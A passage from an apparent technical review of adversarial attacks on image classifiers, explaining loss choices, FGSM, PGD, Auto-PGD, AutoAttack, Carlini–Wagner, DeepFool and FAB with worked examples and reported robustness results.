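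The disagreement with Gao and colleagues may come from targeting. The probability margin gives some weight to classes other than the strongest rival, which can help an untargeted attack but helps little when the target is fixed. Xie and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they followed their main attack with a class-by-class attack on the ten CIFAR-10 models, the combined estimates with DLR, the logit margin and the probability margin differed by at most 0.06 points.

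Their figures also weaken the case for DLR on large label sets. Cross-entropy was competitive on most of the eleven ImageNet models and gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on eight of them. But it also produced the largest single error, on a model that combines several classifiers, where it gave a robust accuracy of 67.6%, compared with 61.1% for DLR and 59.2% for the probability margin.

The most recent comparison is in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026), which tests Square Attack on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Square Attack proposes random square patches and keeps those that improve the loss. With up to 15,000 iterations per image, it succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the logit margin. Because the attack computes no gradients, vanishing gradients cannot explain this gap. The gap shows that the attack accepts different patches under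 the two losses, and that this alone can decide whether it succeeds. This result does not show how large the difference would be for a white-box attack.

Tariolle and Yger call the underlying problem class drift. Cross-entropy increases whenever the true class's probability falls, so successive patches can raise the probability of different wrong classes without making any of them the top prediction. When they ran the cross-entropy attack briefly and then fixed the leading wrong class as its target, success rose to 98.0%. The choice of target mattered, since in a related test with 10,000 iterations, choosing it at random lowered success from 81% to 53%.

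Fixing a target made no significant difference on two models trained to resist attacks, each tested on 50 images. For most of these images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or never succeeded, so a better direction could have helped with only a few. Drift may also be weaker with ten classes than with ImageNet's thousand.

### Choosing a loss and reporting the result

For a white-box attack, a good default loss is the logit margin, targeting each of the few highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. Its sign shows whether the target class outscores the true class, its gradient keeps the same direction under ordinary rescaling of the logits, and the attack doesn't depend on one wrong class remaining the strongest. An additional untargeted run with cross-entropy or the probability margin is useful because it follows a different path and may find adversarial examples that the main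 attack misses. The evaluator should count an image as broken if any run succeeds, and should name the loss used, since two libraries can implement the same attack with different default losses.

An attack should use the loss to search for perturbations, but robustness should still be measured by counting mistakes. Suppose that after the worst perturbation within the budget, one model has a margin of −0.01 on 99 images and 10 on the hundredth, while another has a margin of 0.01 on all 100. The first model looks safer because its average margin is 0.09, compared with 0.01 for the second, but its robust accuracy is only 1%, while the second model's is 100%.

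Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that such reversals are unavoidable with the usual surrogates. They consider worst-case losses over all datasets within a given distance of the original, of which the ordinary per-image budget is a special case. A loss always ranks models in the same order as their robust error only if it is a positive multiple of the error plus a term that depends only on the label. Cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin all fail this condition. Under the researchers' attacks, cross-entropy and the error rate also ranked some pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in opposite orders.

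## Solving the budget-constrained problem

After choosing a distance and a task loss, the attacker searches the permitted region for the input with the lowest loss. White-box attacks do this in steps and compute a new gradient before each one.

### Carrying the gradient back to the pixels

The classifier is a chain of functions, g_θ(f_φ(x)), so its gradient follows from the chain rule. Let J_f be the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and J_g the matrix of derivatives of the logits z with respect to the features. The input gradient of the task loss is

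∇_x L_c = J_fᵀ J_gᵀ ∇_z L_c

Backpropagation works through this product from right to left. It starts with the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, converts them into derivatives with respect to the features, and continues back through the backbone's layers to the pixels. Each stage turns one list of numbers into another, so the computer never has to build the matrices. With 150,528 pixel values and 1,000 features, J_f alone would have about 150 million entries.

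For example, the two-pixel classifier can be split into a backbone with features h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and a head that computes the margin as 3h₁ + h₂ − 2.5, which equals 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 as before. The head passes back the margin's derivatives, which are 3 for h₁ and 1 for h₂. The first pixel affects only h₁, so its derivative is 3. The second affects both features, so its derivative is 3 + 1 = 4.

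People who train a head on a fixed backbone often turn off gradient recording in the backbone to save memory. An attacker has to turn it back on, or the gradient stops at the features and doesn't reach the input.

### The best step under each norm

Close to the current input, the loss is roughly linear in the change δ:

L_c(x + δ) ≈ L_c(x) + g·δ, where g = ∇_x L_c(x)

The best step of size η makes g·δ as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality gives this step for each norm, as it did for the linear classifier. The last two columns show the results for the two-pixel classifier, with the margin as the task loss and η = 0.05.

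| Norm | Best step | Step for g = (3, 4) | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −η sign(g) | (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.35 |
| ℓ2 | −η g / ‖g‖₂ | (−0.03, −0.04) | 0.25 |
| ℓ1 | −η sign(g_i), only on the entry i with the largest \|g_i\| | (0, −0.05) | 0.20 |

None of these steps depends on the gradient's norm, so η controls exactly how far the input moves. The ℓ1 step changes a single value, which would be very slow on a large image, so practical ℓ1 attacks usually spread each step over many of the largest gradient entries by magnitude.

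The ℓ∞ step is so effective on images because every pixel contributes to the change in score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that if a linear score has n weights of average absolute size w̄, changing every input by η can change the score by up to ηw̄n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even when η stays fixed.

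### Spending the whole budget in one step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in the same paper, takes a single ℓ∞ step as long as the budget:

x′ = x_o − ε sign(∇_x L_c(x_o))

The fast gradient sign method needs one forward and one backward pass. On a two-class linear classifier, it solves the problem exactly if the limits on valid pixel values are ignored. With a budget of 0.2, it moves the two-pixel image in one step to (0.3, 0.3), where the margin is −0.4, the lowest value within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They expected the same step to work on deep networks because they thought these were close enough to linear. At the same budget, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits,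 with an average confidence of 97.6%.

FGSM can fail when the loss curves within the budget. Take a classifier with one pixel and the margin

m(x) = 50(x − 0.4)² − 0.2

and start from x = 0.5, where the margin is 0.3. The slope is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 0.2 lowers the pixel to 0.3. There the margin is 0.3 again, because the step has jumped right over the dip. Any value between about 0.34 and 0.46 would have changed the prediction, and a step of only 0.05 would have reached a margin of −0.075. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives the same reason for FGSM's weakness: it always changes the input by the full ε, so it leaves most of the permitted region unexplored.

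Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM's designers wanted speed and did not claim to find the best perturbation, but the method is good enough to expose a fragile model. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that FGSM with a budget of 0.3 cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Resistance to FGSM is poor evidence that a model is robust, however. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to resist FGSM but had no robustness to multi-step attacks. They also mention an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. With a budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier can do no better than give them all the same answer.

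### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many smaller ones. Under ℓ∞, with step size α, it works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel of the original, and clip the result to [0,1].
2. Compute the gradient of the task loss at the current input.
3. Subtract α times the sign of the gradient.
4. Project the result onto the budget: set any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to exactly ε away.
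5. Clip every pixel to [0,1].
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times. Keep the input with the lowest loss, and record any input that the classifier gets wrong.
7. Restart from new random points, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

An earlier version, which Carlini and Wagner credit to Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, started from the original image. Mądry and colleagues used random starting points. For ℓ2, the attacker replaces the gradient's sign in step 3 with the gradient divided by its length, and uses the ℓ2 projection in step 4.

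The clipping in step 5 can decide whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the two-pixel image is (0.95, 0.05), where the margin is 0.55, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. Without clipping, PGD reaches (0.85, −0.05), where the margin is −0.15, but this is not a valid image. Clipping gives the nearest valid image, (0.85, 0), which has a margin of 0.05 and is still classified correctly. The algorithm printed by Xie and colleagues clips to [0,1] only once, at the end. Its output is a valid image, but the attack selects it using the loss before clipping, and clipping may change that loss.

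Starting from x₀ instead of a random point makes PGD easy to follow on the two-pixel classifier. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each full step lowers the margin by 0.35:

| Step | Input | ℓ∞ distance | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 | 1.00 | A |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.05 | 0.65 | A |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.10 | 0.30 | A |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.15 | −0.05 | B |
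| 4 | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.20 | −0.40 | B |
| 5 | (0.30, 0.30), after projection from (0.25, 0.25) | 0.20 | −0.40 | B |

The prediction changes at the third step, but PGD continues to the edge of the budget because the margin is still falling. Its objective does not include distance, so it penalizes a change of 0.20 no more than one of 0.15. Stopping at the first success would give a change of 0.15, which is still above the true minimum of 1/7 ≈ 0.143 because the attack can only stop after a whole step.

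When PGD starts from a random point, even the first perturbation that changes the prediction may use the whole budget. For example, a run that starts at (0.62, 0.34) first changes the prediction at its fourth step, at (0.42, 0.30), which is the full 0.20 from the original input. Evaluators should therefore never report the average size of PGD's perturbations as an estimate of the minimal distortion.

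Mądry and colleagues also tested networks that they had trained against PGD. PGD with several steps lowered accuracy more than the single step of FGSM, and adding more steps and restarts lowered it further. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
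| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs per image | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs per image | 89.3% | – |

### How long the steps should be

PGD can do worse than FGSM if its steps are too short. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found this in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, using small neural networks that detect phishing addresses and malicious network traffic. They averaged accuracy over ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30, measured in standard deviations of each feature. On the phishing data, the average was 61.0% under FGSM and 72.5% under PGD, which made PGD, normally the stronger attack, look weaker. But their PGD took 10 steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.1, and six of the ten budgets were larger than that. They then varied the step size and confirmed that it had caused the anomaly.

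PGD can also fail because its steps are too long. On the one-pixel classifier, PGD with a step of 0.2 alternates forever between 0.5 and 0.3, and the margin is 0.3 at both points. With a step of 0.1, it moves from 0.5 to 0.4, the bottom of the dip.

Momentum can also break the cycle. It adds part of the previous move to the current one, so moves in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose the attack combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. If it has just moved from 0.5 to 0.3, a move of −0.2, and the new step is +0.2, it moves by 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, to 0.4.

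Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced along with AutoAttack, uses both remedies and leaves the evaluator to choose only the number of iterations N. Let P be the projection onto the budget and the valid pixel range. Under ℓ∞, each iteration after the first computes

u = P( x_k − η sign(∇_x L_c(x_k)) )

x_{k+1} = P( x_k + 0.75(u − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}) )

The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range for a pixel, so early steps can cross from one side to the other. At certain checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves η if either of two conditions holds:

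- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint lowered the task loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the attack did not halve η there.

After halving its step size, the attack returns to the best input so far and searches around it with the shorter steps. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and later ones are closer together. With N = 100, they fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At iteration 22, the attack halves the step size if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps lowered the loss. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the step size is ε/64 after iteration 93.

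Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD on 43 models with six versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with DLR. The next table compares the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with that under the PGD version that was most often the best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

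| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the optimiser lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points, less than half as much as replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin did. But Auto-PGD is more useful than the averages suggest, because the best fixed step varied from model to model and an evaluator doesn't know it in advance. On most of the models where Auto-PGD did worse, PGD worked best with the extreme step of 2ε. Croce and Hein describe PGD with such long steps as an informed random search, and suspect that these models' defences had made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient descent.

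Other attacks shorten their steps on a fixed timetable. Xie and colleagues use a cosine schedule,

α_k = ε (1 + cos(π(k − 1)/K))

which also starts at 2ε but falls smoothly towards zero over K steps, whether or not the attack is making progress. Their attack goes through the schedule twice, first for a short exploratory stage and then for the main search.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models*, combine a cosine schedule with momentum and say that Auto-PGD's halving rule was less effective for their purpose. They perturbed images to raise, rather than lower, the model's confidence in the true class, so that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the images had been in its training data. Their result shows that the same optimization methods work with the sign of the loss reversed, but it does not establish which schedule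 is better at causing errors.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. The query counts below are approximate maximums. For FAB, they include three passes per iteration, based on the description in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019).

| Attack | How it searches | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One untargeted run of 100 iterations | 200 |
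| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 100 iterations for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the nearest boundary, 100 iterations for each of the same nine classes | 2,700 |
| Square Attack | Random square patches, without gradients | 5,000 |

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. It therefore runs the attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This gives the same combined robust accuracy as running all four on every image, and it takes less computation.

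One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests classified 8,969 of 10,000 images correctly. It still classified 6,174 of them correctly after the first attack, and at most 5,954 after the second. FAB and Square Attack together caused at most one more misclassification, for a final robust accuracy of 59.53%. Running the attacks in sequence cuts the maximum number of queries on this model by about a third. The saving is much larger on a fragile model, where few images reach the two attacks that need the most queries.

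The last two attacks are there for models on which the first two fail. On a model that its designers had made discontinuous, with 79.28% accuracy on clean images, the four attacks run separately gave these results:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

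FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack, which does not use gradients, succeeded on the most. Accuracy under the four attacks combined is lower than under any one of them because they succeeded on partly different images. The paper that proposed this defence reported 52.4%.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Targeted DLR was the most reliable attack in the ensemble, coming within 12 points of the best individual attack on every model, whereas Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind on one model.

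AutoAttack is still the usual reference. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) sets out the halving rule and four attacks that Croce and Hein published six years earlier, and uses RobustBench to survey the field. Some researchers have cut AutoAttack down because it is slow. Xie and colleagues complain that running it often takes longer than training the model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB and reduces the attacks from 100 steps to 40, because attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early and extra steps rarely break the others. The accuracies it reports are about 0.5% above those on RobustBench. This error always overstates robustness, and although it is small for a rough comparison, it can change the order of closely ranked models.

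### Whether the search has finished

Mądry and colleagues tested how much it matters that PGD can settle in a local optimum. For five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss levelled off. The final inputs were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their cross-entropy values were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better solutions than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated inputs with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods would be unlikely to find them.

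This is weaker support for a short attack than it seems. Runs that end with similar losses can still end on opposite sides of the decision boundary. This is presumably why the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST model fell from 93.2% with one run to 90.4% with 20. If each run has a 10% chance of getting an image misclassified, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance.

Similar losses are also not necessarily the highest attainable. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on 1,000 images at seven step sizes, attacking models that included Mądry and colleagues' own. The loss levelled off at every step size, but Auto-PGD always reached a higher cross-entropy. On the MNIST model, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for each of the two Auto-PGD attacks. Square Attack does not refute the conjecture, which covers only gradient-based attacks, but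 an evaluator cares about any input that makes the model misclassify.

Liang and colleagues raised the iteration limit from AutoAttack's default of 100 to 500 for 88 images from CIFAR-10, and to 1,000 for 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For many images, Auto-PGD found its best loss only after iteration 100. The best iteration varied widely between images, and even the higher limits might have stopped some runs before they finished improving. They conclude that the default mostly stops the optimisation too early.

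Part of this delay arises because Auto-PGD's checkpoints depend on the iteration limit N. With N = 500, Auto-PGD can first halve its step size at iteration 110, after a default run of 100 iterations would have finished. So even if a long run reaches its best loss late, a 100-iteration run could still have reached a similar loss, because it shortens its steps much sooner. Croce and Hein found that with a larger N, the loss improved more slowly but ended at a better value.

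A better loss also matters only if it changes a prediction. Liang and colleagues' solver, PWCF, stops when the input is nearly stationary (no small permitted move would improve the loss much) and violates the constraints by less than a set tolerance. In four tests with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, adding PWCF's successes to those of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and the logit margin lowered robust accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.40 points. PWCF took about ten times as long as Auto-PGD.

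An attack with a principled stopping test can still be weak, because the stationary point where it stops may be a poor local optimum. With cross-entropy and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, PWCF alone, which has such a test, left accuracy at 88.71%, while Auto-PGD lowered it to 69.44%.

The shape of the loss curve is also a poor guide to robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD on 3,000 correctly classified clothing images per model. Two models trained against attacks, one with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2, had similar average loss curves but substantially different robust accuracies. They differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first misclassification. The study used a single small architecture, but one such pair is enough to show that a loss that has levelled off is a poor indicator of how many images the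 attack has caused a model to misclassify.

Restarts and longer runs both draw on the same limited computation. PWCF runs ten random starts for 20 iterations each, then continues only the most promising one for up to 400 iterations. This takes about 600 iterations instead of the 4,000 needed to finish all ten, but it risks dropping a run that would have succeeded later. With Auto-PGD, an evaluator who wants a longer search should start a new run on the surviving images with a larger iteration budget N rather than continue an old run, because the old run's steps may already be too short to leave the current optimum.

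## Solving the minimal-distortion problem

Projected gradient descent works on the budget-constrained problem because it is easy to move an input back inside the budget. The equivalent step is hard in the minimal-distortion problem, where the constraint is that the classifier gets the input wrong. Moving the original input to the nearest point that satisfies this constraint is the same as solving the minimal-distortion problem.

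### Why the constraint is hard

The constraint depends on the network's output, so it is highly nonlinear, and plain gradient descent on the distance does not enforce it. The input never moves if the descent starts at the original image, because the distance is already zero. Starting at an adversarial example moves the input straight back to the original, across the decision boundary.

The set of misclassified inputs is also usually non-convex, so a straight line between two of its members can leave the set. Suppose a one-pixel classifier predicts class A, the true class, only for brightnesses between 0.3 and 0.8. It misclassifies 0.2 and 0.9 but correctly classifies their midpoint, 0.55. An attack on an image at 0.6 may end at either boundary. The upper boundary is 0.2 away and the lower one is 0.3 away, but an attack that has reached the lower boundary cannot reach the closer one with small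 moves.

### Penalty methods

A penalty method moves the constraint into the objective. In the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, the attacker minimises

c‖δ‖ + loss(x_o + δ, t), with x_o + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ

where the loss is typically the cross-entropy for the target class t. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients. One version of it accepts limits on each variable, so the pixels stay valid. This is the L-BFGS attack, and its c multiplies the distance, whereas in most later attacks c multiplies the task loss.

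The attacker repeats the minimisation for several values of c to find the largest one whose solution still reaches the target class, because a smaller c penalises distance less and permits a larger change. Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the smallest such c, which appears to be a slip. On the two-pixel classifier, c = 3 gives a change of length 0.12, which leaves the prediction unchanged, c = 2.5 gives 0.20, which is exactly on the boundary, and c = 1 gives 0.48, which is past it. Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would be exact if the loss were convex, as it is in this example, but that it is only an approximation for neural networks.

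Carlini and Wagner replaced the cross-entropy with the clamped logit margin, the best of the seven objectives they compared. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x_o‖₂² + c · max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, 0 ), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

On the two-pixel classifier, a change of length s directly against the gradient has the objective s² + c · max(1 − 5s, 0). Before the boundary at s = 0.2, the objective is lowest at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.05, the attack stops at length 0.125, where the margin is still 0.375 and the prediction has not changed. With c = 0.08, it reaches the boundary. With any larger c, the exact solution stays there, since the clamped loss is zero past the boundary and a longer change would only increase s².

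The attacker optimises w, which can take any value, and the formula uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) to convert it to a valid pixel brightness between 0 and 1. The gradient shrinks near the ends of this range. The derivative of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.095 at a brightness of 0.95 and zero for a pure black or white pixel. A pure black or white pixel would also need an infinite w, so implementations shrink the range slightly before converting the image.

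Carlini and Wagner also tried two simpler ways to keep pixels in range. One clips the pixels after every step, which interferes with optimisers that use information from earlier steps, such as those with momentum. The other clips them only inside the objective, where a pixel that has gone far out of range has a zero gradient and can get stuck. For random target classes, the average distance was 3.47 with the tanh variable, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. These figures suggest that clipping after each step would have worked as well as the tanh variable, the attack's best-known feature.

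The weight c matters more. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but found more distant examples. A large c does not worsen the exact solution on the two-pixel classifier. The greater distances on MNIST come from gradient descent, which takes larger steps when c is large. With c = 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step on the two-pixel classifier has length 0.5, which is 2.5 times the distance to the boundary. The distance term then gradually pulls the input back. On a deep network, a step that large can move the input near a boundary much further from the original than the closest one.

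Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases, this choice gave a distance within 5% of the best found across all tested values of c, and in 98% it was within 30%. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of an open-source attack library, describes a search that can double c until a run succeeds, then narrows the interval, and keeps the closest adversarial example from all the runs. On the two-pixel classifier, doubling c from 0.01 gives perturbations of length 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the fourth run succeeds.

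This search makes the attack slow. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c with 10,000 iterations each, or 400,000 queries per image and target. They needed fewer, since the optimiser, Adam, came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to save time, but then the attacker has to guess a suitable value for every image. Carlini and Wagner also restart the descent from random points that are no further from the original than the closest adversarial example found so far.

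The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ distances give gradient descent too little information to minimize them directly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes both variants as iterative procedures built around the basic attack. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack, finds the changed pixels that contribute least to the result, permanently restores their original values, and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the remaining pixels. It stops when too few pixels remain to change the prediction. The procedure can't remove any more pixels from the resulting set, but a different, smaller set may exist.

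The ℓ∞ distance has a gradient only for the pixel with the largest change, so gradient descent would reduce the change to that pixel, then to another, and make little progress. Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold. When all the changes fit under the threshold, they lower the threshold by a tenth and continue from the current image.

### Adjusting the weight during the run

Two attacks from 2021 avoid the repeated runs by changing c during a single run. ALMA, by Jérôme Rony and colleagues, uses an augmented Lagrangian, and PDPGD, by Alexander Matyasko and Lap-Pui Chau, uses a primal-dual method.

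A primal-dual method alternates between two updates. One lowers the penalised objective by changing the input, and the other raises c while the classifier is still right and lowers it once the classifier is wrong. On the two-pixel classifier with squared ℓ2 distance and no clamp, the solution for a given c has length 2.5c, so only c = 0.08 gives the correct answer. Suppose the attack solves for the input each time and then adds 0.04 times the margin to c:

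| c | Length of the change | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.065 | 0.1625 | 0.1875 |
| 0.0725 | 0.1813 | 0.0938 |
| 0.0763 | 0.1906 | 0.0469 |

Each update halves the remaining error. In practice, attacks take only one gradient step on the input between updates of c, so a single run replaces the whole search.

PDPGD uses a proximal step to handle distances that lack a useful gradient. After a gradient step on the task loss gives a change v, the attack replaces v with the u that minimises ½‖u − v‖₂² + λ‖u‖, where λ sets the weight on distance. For ℓ1, this reduces the magnitude of every entry by λ, stopping at zero, so with λ = 0.02 the change (−0.12, −0.01) becomes (−0.10, 0). For ℓ0, it keeps entries with magnitude above √(2λ) and sets the others to zero. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ have their own proximal steps. Scionis and colleagues found the ℓ0 step too blunt and replaced it with a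 smoother one to get sparser changes.

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term to the penalty. With L for the task loss and ρ for the strength of that term, the standard form is

‖δ‖₂² + [ max(0, c + ρL)² − c² ] / (2ρ)

and after each minimisation the new weight is max(0, c + ρL). With c = 0.05 and ρ = 0.72, the minimum on the two-pixel classifier is at length 0.1925 and the new c is 0.077, so one update removes 90% of the error. Once L falls below −c/ρ the penalty is constant, which has much the same effect as clamping. It also helps with the three candidate inputs from earlier, where the unclamped penalty could not select the right one, B, with any weight. Treating their distances as the first term, c = 1 and ρ = 10 give 6 for A, 0.95 for B and 1.15 for C.

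ALMA smooths the changes in c from step to step and increases ρ when the task loss is not falling fast enough. Scionis and colleagues use it for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The method needs only a gradient of the distance, and Rony and colleagues also applied it to SSIM, CIEDE2000 and LPIPS.

### Stepping to a linear approximation of the boundary

For a linear classifier the nearest adversarial example has a formula. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply that formula to a deep network repeatedly. With two classes, each step treats the margin as linear around the current input x and moves to the point where that linear function is zero:

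δ = − m(x) ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖₂²

On the two-pixel classifier the first step is −1 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16), which leads straight to the exact answer, (0.38, 0.34). The earlier one-pixel classifier with margin 50(x − 0.4)² − 0.2 takes more steps:

| Step | Input | Margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50000 | 0.300 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.47000 | 0.045 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.46357 | 0.0021 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0.46325 | 0.000005 | 6.3 |

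This is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. It approaches the boundary quickly, but here it always stays on the side where the classifier is right. DeepFool therefore multiplies the total change by 1.02 at the end. That moves the input to 0.4625, where the margin is −0.005, but makes the distance 2% longer than necessary.

With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary as (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₂ and steps towards the closest boundary. In the earlier linear example, where the runner-up's boundary was 0.2 away and the third class's was 0.1 away, DeepFool would choose the third class, while an attack that follows the largest wrong logit would choose the runner-up. For other ℓp distances, DeepFool uses the dual norm in the estimate and changes the step to match. Comparing the classes takes one backward pass per class, which is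 fast with ten classes but slow with a thousand.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the two attacks available at the time. Each entry gives the average length of the change as a share of the image's length, then the time per image on a laptop.

| Attack | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 20%, 0.11 s | 2.3%, 1.1 s |
| L-BFGS | 25%, over 4 s | 2.4%, over 50 s |
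| FGSM | 100%, 0.02 s | 12%, 0.18 s |

DeepFool found perturbations as small as or smaller than those of L-BFGS, in much less time. This comparison is more informative than the one with FGSM because DeepFool and L-BFGS both minimise ℓ2 distance. FGSM was at a disadvantage because it had to use a single ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

DeepFool's formula leaves out the pixel range, so the output may be an invalid image. Each step is also the shortest from the current input rather than from the original, so the total perturbation may be larger than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

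The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2019, corrects both. It projects onto the part of the linearised boundary that lies inside the pixel range, which it can do quickly for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It also projects two points, the current input x_k and the original x_o, and mixes the results:

x_{k+1} = (1 − α)(x_k + ηδ_k) + α(x_o + ηδ_o)

Here δ_k and δ_o are the shortest changes that take x_k and x_o onto the linearised boundary, and η, usually 1.05, adds a small overshoot. The share α is ‖δ_k‖ / (‖δ_k‖ + ‖δ_o‖), capped, usually at 0.1.

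Suppose an attack on the two-pixel classifier has reached (0.30, 0.30), where the margin is −0.4. The closest boundary point to this input is (0.348, 0.364), which is 0.2040 from the original. The closest boundary point to the original is (0.38, 0.34). If we ignore the overshoot, FAB takes a weighted average of these two boundary points, with 90% of the weight on the first, which gives (0.351, 0.362), at distance 0.2032 from the original. After each success, FAB also moves the input a tenth of the way back towards the original before the next projection. Repeating these steps moves the input along the boundary towards the point closest to the original.

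FAB's untargeted version needs the gradient of every class, like DeepFool. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) found that it took an average of 84 milliseconds per query on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 24 to 27 for four other ℓ2 attacks. The targeted version, which AutoAttack uses, targets one wrong class per run. Liang and colleagues ran FAB for as many iterations as Auto-PGD, beyond the default 100, and on many images FAB also found its best result only after the 100th iteration.

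### Moving the budget

Another approach runs projected gradient descent but changes the budget ε between steps. The attacker lowers ε when the current input is adversarial and raises it otherwise. Unlike a binary search over budgets, this doesn't restart the attack for each new budget.

In 2018, Rony and colleagues introduced Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack that adjusts ε at each iteration. Each iteration takes a gradient step that raises the cross-entropy, multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the current input fools the classifier and by 1 + γ if it doesn't, and then rescales the total perturbation to length ε. The gradient thus determines only the perturbation's direction, since the rule for ε sets its length.

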